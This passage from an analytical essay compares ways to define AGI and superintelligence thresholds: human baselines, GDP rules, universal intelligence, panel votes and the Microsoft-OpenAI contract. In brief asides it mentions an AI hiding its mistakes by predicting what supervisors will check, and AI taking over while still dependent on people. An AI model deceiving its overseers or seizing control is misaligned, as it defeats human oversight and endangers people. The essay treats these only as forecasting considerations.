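A fixed lead of 100 points shortens the dispute from 1.4 years to 0.8. Requiring twice the baseline doesn't shorten it, because doubling every baseline leaves their ratios unchanged. It also makes the status of an AI scoring 300 disputed when it was clear before, since that score now exceeds some thresholds and misses others. If people also disagree about how large the gap should be, the dispute lasts longer than it would with no gap. A lead of 1,000 points nearly eliminates the dispute, but only by delaying when AI crosses the thresholds by about six years.

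All of this assumes exponential growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, but they don't know whether abilities will grow exponentially or linearly. If the AI's score rises by a steady 20 points a year, the dispute lasts four years with or without a gap of 100 points. If the score grows tenfold a year, the dispute lasts only three months even with no gap. Someone who expects abilities to grow that fast has little reason to worry about the baseline, because rapid progress would soon end the dispute even without a gap.

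In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a vaguely bounded region that we are driving towards. A driver going from Paris to the Alps can't name the kilometre where the Alps begin, but she knows that she isn't there when she leaves Paris and that she is there when she reaches a high mountain pass. Requiring a large gap over humans is like changing her destination to "deep in the Alps", which has another vague boundary further along the road. The vagueness hardly matters if she is only deciding whether to pack a coat, but it matters a lot if she has bet on arriving before noon. Forecasting the year in which superintelligence arrives is like making that bet.

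Requiring a gap still has one advantage over requiring an AI only to beat the highest baseline proposed so far, here 180. Somebody may propose a baseline of 190 next year, and the gap protects the verdict against such later proposals.

### Tasks with no room for a gap

Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, have a ceiling that makes a large gap over humans impossible, which is why Yudkowsky's definition accepts optimal play. The same problem affects serious work such as forecasting.

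The preprint *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reports results from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The tournament used Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2, with random guessing at 0.5. At the end of the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37.

If the superforecasters count as the best humans, the rule of twice the gap requires a superintelligence to lead them by 0.24, twice their own 0.12 lead over the others. It would have to score 0.01, which is close to perfect foresight. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had improved to 0.07. If the others had stayed at 0.37, a superintelligence would have needed a score of −0.53, which is impossible.

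The result is very different if we measure the same tournament in days instead of errors. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. By the same rule, a superintelligence would have to match that accuracy at 700 days, which is demanding but not obviously impossible. So whether a superintelligent forecaster can exist depends on the unit we use.

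The preprint also discusses a more general argument that ceilings are common. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence points out that small uncertainties add up as one predicts further ahead, as in weather forecasting, until more computing power no longer helps. If most important decisions depend on events that nobody can predict, even an excellent mind has only a limited advantage.

The preprint replies that limits to prediction don't show that humans are close to them. The superforecasters are evidence for this, since they did much better than other participants despite having no special expertise on most of the questions. An AI can also be much faster than humans at a task where it can't be much better. If a human team needs a month to produce the best possible translation of a contract and an AI needs a minute, the gap is enormous, but Chalmers would not count it because it is a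 gap in speed. A definition meant to cover tasks with a ceiling on quality has to specify whether speed is enough.

### Deutsch's argument against gaps in kind

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any mind could be to us what we are to animals. His argument, as he gives it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* and in the passages of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, runs as follows:

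1. The brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. The limits of human hardware are therefore limits of speed and memory.
3. People can extend both with the same technology that makes the other mind fast.
4. If there were still things that people could never understand, part of the world would have no explanation within our reach, and believing in such things is like believing in the supernatural.

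Deutsch accepts a difference in kind between people and animals. In his view, a wolf acts on very sophisticated knowledge in its genes, whereas people create new explanations. But he thinks a mind either can create explanations or can't, so no mind could surpass ours in the same way. If he is right, nothing could fit the mouse comparison.

The third step is doubtful in practice. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, questions whether people can easily expand the speed and memory of their brains. A computer on the desk isn't the same as a faster brain, because the person's slow brain still has to process its results. Deutsch likes Einstein's remark that "my pencil and I are more clever than I". A commenter in the online discussion replies that the understanding may then belong to the person and the pencil together, and adds that a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of logic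 without knowing what they were for. Another commenter argues that a limit on memory also limits which theories a person can hold in mind, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind.

The fourth step seems weaker still. An explanation might be too long for a human to take in over a lifetime, but that would not make it supernatural, and a larger mind could use it.

Even if Deutsch is right, his argument applies only to gaps in kind. Suppose an AI does a thousand years of human research in one year. People could perhaps understand all of it in principle, but they would be 999 years behind by the end of that year. For most purposes, that gap matters as much as a difference in kind. The definitions that count speed, or that compare the AI with a large group over ten years, don't depend on whether Deutsch is right.

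### Whether people could recognise the gap

If an AI is far more capable than humans, we may be unable to tell by how much, because people who grade its work can miss what is good about it. When human preferences count as the right answers, as in the benchmark of research proposals described earlier, having better judgement than those humans lowers the AI's score.

For some work this isn't a problem, because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. Predictions about next year also become easy to check once the year is over. But success on such tasks shows only that the AI is good enough to do them. A system slightly better than the best mathematicians and one vastly better could both pass.

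People can also use linking to measure larger gaps, through a chain of systems. Suppose the first system wins three out of every four contests against the best human, the second wins three out of four against the first, and so on up to a fifth. If the odds multiply, as they do in the rating systems used for chess, the fifth system's odds of beating the human are 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1. Measuring such odds directly would take thousands of games, but the steps between neighbouring systems are easy to measure. This method doesn't show how many steps make a superintelligence, and it works only where someone can decide who won.

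Epistemic efficiency is also testable, at least relative to a particular group of people. Researchers could collect 1,000 numerical forecasts from an AI and ask experts whether each one is too high or too low. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If the experts were right 55% of the time, the AI would not be efficient relative to them. If they did no better than guessing, other experts, or the same experts helped by another AI, might still do better. Researchers therefore still have to choose which people and tools to test the AI against.

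Instrumental efficiency is much harder to test because people usually see the results of only one plan. If an AI rejects a plan that looks better to every expert, it may have made a mistake or seen something they missed.

### Augmented humans

People with better tools might also close the gap. Chalmers rules this out by stipulation. He fixes the human baseline at current standards and counts people with brain implants, or with minds extended by technology, as artificial. If such a person becomes intelligent enough, she counts as an AI+. But it is hard to say at what point a person becomes artificial in this sense, since a mathematician with a laptop also does part of her thinking with a machine.

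He also expects that enhanced brains would eventually fall behind, because their biological core would limit their speed and perhaps their abilities. Genewein and colleagues give similar reasons. An AI can copy itself along with everything it has learned, share experience among its copies, and run faster on better chips. Faster computers help people too, but they help AI more. These are good reasons to expect a growing gap between AI and people with ordinary tools, but weaker reasons to expect one between AI and people who use that same AI.

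With a rolling baseline, requiring a gap makes the crossing date even more uncertain. In the earlier example, where AI output grew by 50% a year and human output by 20%, the AI passed the rolling baseline 1.4 years after the frozen one. If the AI has to reach twice the baseline, it takes 3.4 years with the frozen baseline and 6.2 with the rolling one, so the difference grows to 2.8 years.

Requiring k times a rolling baseline delays the crossing by ln k/(a − g), where a and g are the logarithmic growth rates of AI and human output. For a doubling, the delay is 3.1 years if human output grows by 20% a year and 20.4 years if it grows by 45%. Which tools people may use therefore matters more with a gap than without one.

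### Forecasts that assume a large gap

Forecasters sometimes assume a large gap and ask what would happen next, for example whether people could stay in control of an AI that far surpasses them. This lets someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 compare their views on what it would do. The exact boundary also matters less. Genewein and colleagues deliberately leave their threshold rough because they want to discuss how AI could get from AGI to something far beyond it, which only requires the two to be clearly different.

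But a forecast of the risk given a large gap covers only the futures in which the gap appears. Suppose AI reaches the required gap in 40 of 100 possible futures and causes a catastrophe in 8 of those. In the other 60, AI is less capable but still causes a catastrophe in 9. The forecast should then be 20%. A reader who multiplies this by the 40% chance of the gap gets 8% and may mistake that for the total risk from AI, which is 17%.

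Some of those 9 futures may have no superintelligence because the catastrophe prevented it. Chalmers lists disasters and active prevention among what could stop AI from reaching AI++. If an early disaster leads governments to halt development, a question that assumes superintelligence leaves that disaster out.

AI could also surpass every human but never by the required gap. Chalmers considers the possibility that each improvement is smaller than the last, for example 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, the AI would level off about 21% above where it started. It might be the most capable researcher and hacker in the world for decades without counting as superintelligent.

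Even if the gap does appear, it could come years after an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would arrive less than a year after an Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years, which leaves a 40% chance of three years or more. In a 2026 comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the interval is one year with Kokotajlo's settings for the project's model, and 1.75 years if Lifland's estimate of how quickly AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments replaces Kokotajlo's.

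The project also has a milestone between the two, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such an AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. By these definitions, most remote workers could lose their jobs to AI before ASI exists, so an unemployment forecast that begins when ASI arrives would start too late.

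Dangerous abilities may also arrive early. Yudkowsky thinks most problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, should first appear before full superintelligence. He writes that superintelligence is usually enough to produce such a problem but rarely necessary, and he recommends identifying the particular ability that causes it. For example, an AI that hides its mistakes from its supervisors must be good at predicting what they will check, but it need not be good at chemistry. Chalmers similarly points out that we care about specific abilities, such as making weapons or doing science, and that how closely each one follows general intelligence is a further question.

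A forecast that assumes a large gap is therefore most useful alongside forecasts of how likely the gap is to appear by a given date and what harm AI could do before then.

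## Thresholds that do not compare AI with humans

If a threshold requires AI to outperform humans by some margin, someone still has to choose which humans to compare it with. A threshold can avoid that choice by referring to a real-world consequence, a score on an absolute scale, a panel's verdict or a calendar date.

### AI that could survive without people

In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to propose a completely self-sufficient AI population as a new milestone. AI systems would reach it once they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

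The AIs would need robots to repair power lines and data centres and eventually to replace them. To grow, the AIs would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations. As long as the power stays on, it doesn't matter whether a robot repairs a transformer better than an electrician with or without tools.

Ability alone isn't enough to meet this threshold. An AI that could maintain the power stations may still fail if the people who maintain them now die, because it has no robots in place. Cotra considers this an advantage, because people who disagree about how soon AI will be put to use will make different forecasts. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to, while someone else might expect regulation to delay this for decades. She thinks an AI population that could survive without people might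 exist within five years and probably will within ten.

Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But AI could be dangerous before it reaches the milestone. As she points out, it could take control while it still depends on people for physical work. An AI that didn't care about its own survival, or a person using AI to design a virus, wouldn't have to wait for self-sufficiency either.

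Nobody will remove all the people to test whether AI is self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and it isn't clear how easily machines could replace the remaining workers. Suppose machines do 99.9% of the work and people only inspect one kind of valve. Without people, the robots might learn to inspect valves within a week, or the power might fail within a year. Engineers could test a single power station without people for a year, but that wouldn't show what happens when parts that last twenty years wear out. AI could therefore become self-sufficient years before anyone agreed that it had.

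It is hard to think of anything except AI that could trigger this threshold by itself, though ordinary factory automation would help. A war that destroyed the chip factories or a law requiring human operators in power stations could block it.

### World output 15% above its previous high

Economic output is much easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One question was whether the world's real GDP (its yearly output, adjusted for inflation) would exceed 115% of the highest figure for any full prior year by 2100. A survey after the tournament used the same condition to define "transformative AI". Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the survey answers to both versions:

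| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | Output above 115% of its previous high by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Domain experts | 15% | 5% |

Both columns describe the same event, but the second allows thirty more years for it. Its figures should therefore be at least as high, yet they are lower in every row. Some respondents probably reacted to the words "transformative AI" instead of the definition, which can happen even when the threshold is precise.

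The comparison with the previous high prevents one kind of false alarm. If a war cuts world output from 100 to 80 and output recovers to 96 the next year, it has grown by 20% but is still below the required 115. Other false alarms are possible because the condition doesn't involve AI. A very cheap source of energy could cause a boom, or statisticians could change how they measure output.

The rule can also miss a transformation, because the level to beat rises every year. An economy that grows by 14% a year never meets the condition, even though it is 3.7 times as large after ten years.

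AI could also become very powerful without raising output this quickly. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers a world where governments keep strong AI out of sectors such as housing and medicine. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI might take over before growth accelerates, in which case GDP statistics would give no warning.

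Even without a disaster, GDP growth is a late signal. In a September 2026 working paper from Anthropic, growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Statisticians publish a year's output only after the year has ended, and then revise it. METR lists a lower threshold of 10% a year, which Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, has suggested. Growth would reach that threshold sooner, but it has the same weaknesses.

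The result also depends on how statisticians value AI. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000%. Each year, spending grew about 2.4-fold and output about 21-fold, so the price of a given amount of AI work fell by almost 90%.

Suppose AI makes up 1 of an economy's 100 units of output, grows at these rates for a year, and nothing else changes:

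- At last year's prices, output rises from 100 to 99 + 21 = 120, which is growth of 20%.
- At this year's prices, last year's AI work was worth only 2.4/21 = 0.11. Output rises from 99.11 to 99 + 2.4 = 101.4, which is growth of 2.3%.

The same economy passes the threshold under one method and misses it by a wide margin under the other. US statisticians combine the two by taking the square root of their product, which gives about 11%. In practice they would probably report a lower figure, because it is hard to measure how much AI has improved.

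### A score over all possible tasks

A mathematical definition of intelligence would avoid both people and prices. The best-known one comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

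The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It can be a game, a puzzle or a job.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
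- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

An invented case with only two environments shows how the score works. In the first, the agent earns rewards by alternating between two buttons, and the shortest description takes 3 bits. The second is chess, at 10 bits. (Real descriptions would be longer.) A simple learning program earns 0.9 in the button game and 0.2 at chess. A chess program earns 0.1 and 1. Their scores are

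learner: 0.9/2³ + 0.2/2¹⁰ = 0.113

chess program: 0.1/2³ + 1/2¹⁰ = 0.013.

The learner scores about eight times as high, although it plays chess badly. Legg and Hutter intend this result, and they expect Deep Blue to score very low because it can do only one complicated thing.

Nobody can compute the exact score, because E contains infinitely many environments and the complexity K is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program will eventually finish. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but any such test can use only a finite sample of environments.

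A deeper problem is that the ranking depends on the choice of reference machine. Suppose a different machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 3 bits and the button game takes 10. The learner now scores 0.026 and the chess program 0.125, so their order reverses.

Changing the reference machine alters the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the environment is. That is negligible for many purposes, but here the complexity is in the exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it gets nearly the highest possible score. They construct this machine by putting most of the weight on an environment that gives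 no further reward once an agent departs from the chosen agent's behaviour. A similar construction can make the theoretically perfect agent for one machine score close to zero on another.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory criterion for choosing a natural one instead. One could require that programs translate easily to and from some ordinary computer, but someone would still have to choose that computer.

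The score may also have little to do with the tasks people care about. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score. A hundred bits is about a dozen letters of ordinary text, and describing a task such as translating a contract surely takes far more. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but supports the attempt to measure performance across many environments.

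Legg and Hutter do not know how well people would score, either. They suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. A forecaster who wanted to know when AI will pass the human score would therefore have to test humans, and make all the choices that involves. Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the 2026 paper by Genewein and colleagues, which uses the score only as informal support for the idea that intelligence has no natural stopping point at the human level. The paper's working definitions of AGI and ASI instead compare AI with people.

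### Letting a panel decide

A panel can judge AI without a formula, as in LEAP's majority vote on AGI. The forecast is then about a verdict, which depends on both the event and the judges:

P(yes) = P(AGI) · P(yes if AGI) + P(no AGI) · P(yes if no AGI).

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2040. She thinks the panel has an 80% chance of recognising AGI if it arrives and a 10% chance of wrongly announcing it if it doesn't. She should then put the chance of a "yes" at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. This is close to her 30% for AGI only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the panel says yes, her estimates imply a 23% chance that it is wrong.

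One question in the 2022 tournament depended on a single judge, Nick Bostrom, affirming that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and experts 45.5%. The later survey defined the arrival of AGI as either cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070 and experts 25%. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, and Bostrom may have a less demanding definition. Still, the forecasts suggest that many people expected him to affirm AGI well before AI could replace workers. Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs a substitute judge.

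### The dispute over LEAP's 23%

LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 is further removed from the event, because respondents predict each scenario's share of a vote. On average, they predicted a 23% share for the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a probability.

In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* explained the mistake using the example of a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks the probability of an eruption is just over 50% may answer 100%.

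The institute's reading would have been right if forecasters had known that they would lose points according to the square of their error, and had worked out their best answer accordingly. Under that rule, the best answer is the average of the possible results. With a 51% chance of an eruption and unanimous volcanologists, that average is 51%, which equals the probability.

It also requires a panel that will be unanimous and correct, which is unlikely for AI. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panelists to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, so even if she reports it accurately, her answer overstates the 20% probability she assigns to rapid progress.

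A co-author of the report defended the method as "intersubjective resolution", or settling a question by the judgment of a group. The institute can then reward accurate forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about what happened. Such disagreement is already a problem, since the critic thought the slow scenario was close to AGI, while some participants thought AI had already achieved it.

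By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world best matches the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but the probabilities are still missing because the institute never asked for them. It could have asked each person for both a probability and a predicted vote.

The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority of panelists will vote that AGI has arrived. But panelists who publicly forecast AGI for 2050 may later take part in that vote, which gives them a stake in the result. Judges' standards can also drift, as they did on Chatbot Arena.

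Media reports are no better for this purpose. Journalists can reliably report who won an election because officials count the votes, but for AGI they mostly have the claims of companies and critics. Historians would have more evidence, but they take a long time. Transformative AI is often defined as software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and historians popularized the term "Industrial Revolution" only in the 1880s, about a century after the revolution began.

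### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake, tried several of these methods and ended up using dates. Under their early agreements, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end when OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a December 2024 report that the companies had defined AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Someone still had to judge whether the systems could earn that much, because the definition did not require them to have earned it already. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare this too early.

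The companies changed the terms twice, and OpenAI published both statements (OpenAI (2025) gives the October terms and OpenAI (2026) the April ones):

| Term | 28 October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until an independent expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
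| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud | Until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud provider |

The October agreement already included the years 2030 and 2032. In April, the payments stopped depending on AGI. They now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the April statement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause is gone. That is the natural reading, although the statement doesn't explicitly abolish the panel and the full contract isn't public.

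Dates suit this contract because the companies mainly needed to know who pays whom and for how long. Under the October terms, an early verdict would have saved OpenAI money and cost Microsoft the same money, so each side had a reason to dispute any borderline case. A fixed date avoids that dispute, but it carries no information about AI, because payments end in 2030 whether OpenAI's models have stagnated or taken over most office work.

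### What each threshold gives up

| Threshold | Checkability | Relevance | Resistance to drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI | Poor near the boundary, because nobody can run the test | High for the risk of extinction, lower for jobs | Good, though simpler chips or robots would make it easier to reach |
| Output above 115% of its previous high | Good, but only after the year ends | High for the economy, poor as a warning | Mixed, since the level to beat rises and statistical methods change |
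| Universal intelligence | None for the exact score | Doubtful, because very simple tasks dominate | Perfect once someone fixes the reference machine |
| Panel vote | Good, if the panel still exists | Potentially high, depending on the definition and the judges | Poor, because members and their standards change |
| Calendar date | Perfect | None | Perfect |

Self-sufficient AI and the output threshold avoid disputes over which humans to compare AI with and which tools those humans may use. But whether AI reaches these thresholds depends on robots, laws and investment as well as on what AI can do, so they can't replace a human baseline for someone who wants to know whether an AI translates contracts better than a lawyer's usual translator.

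A date can also supplement another threshold. Under the October agreement, research rights would have ended in 2030 even if the panel had not recognised AGI by then. Forecasters can likewise ask whether a panel will recognise AGI before 2040. The question then has an answer by 2040 at the latest, though a "no" may mean only that the panel was slow.
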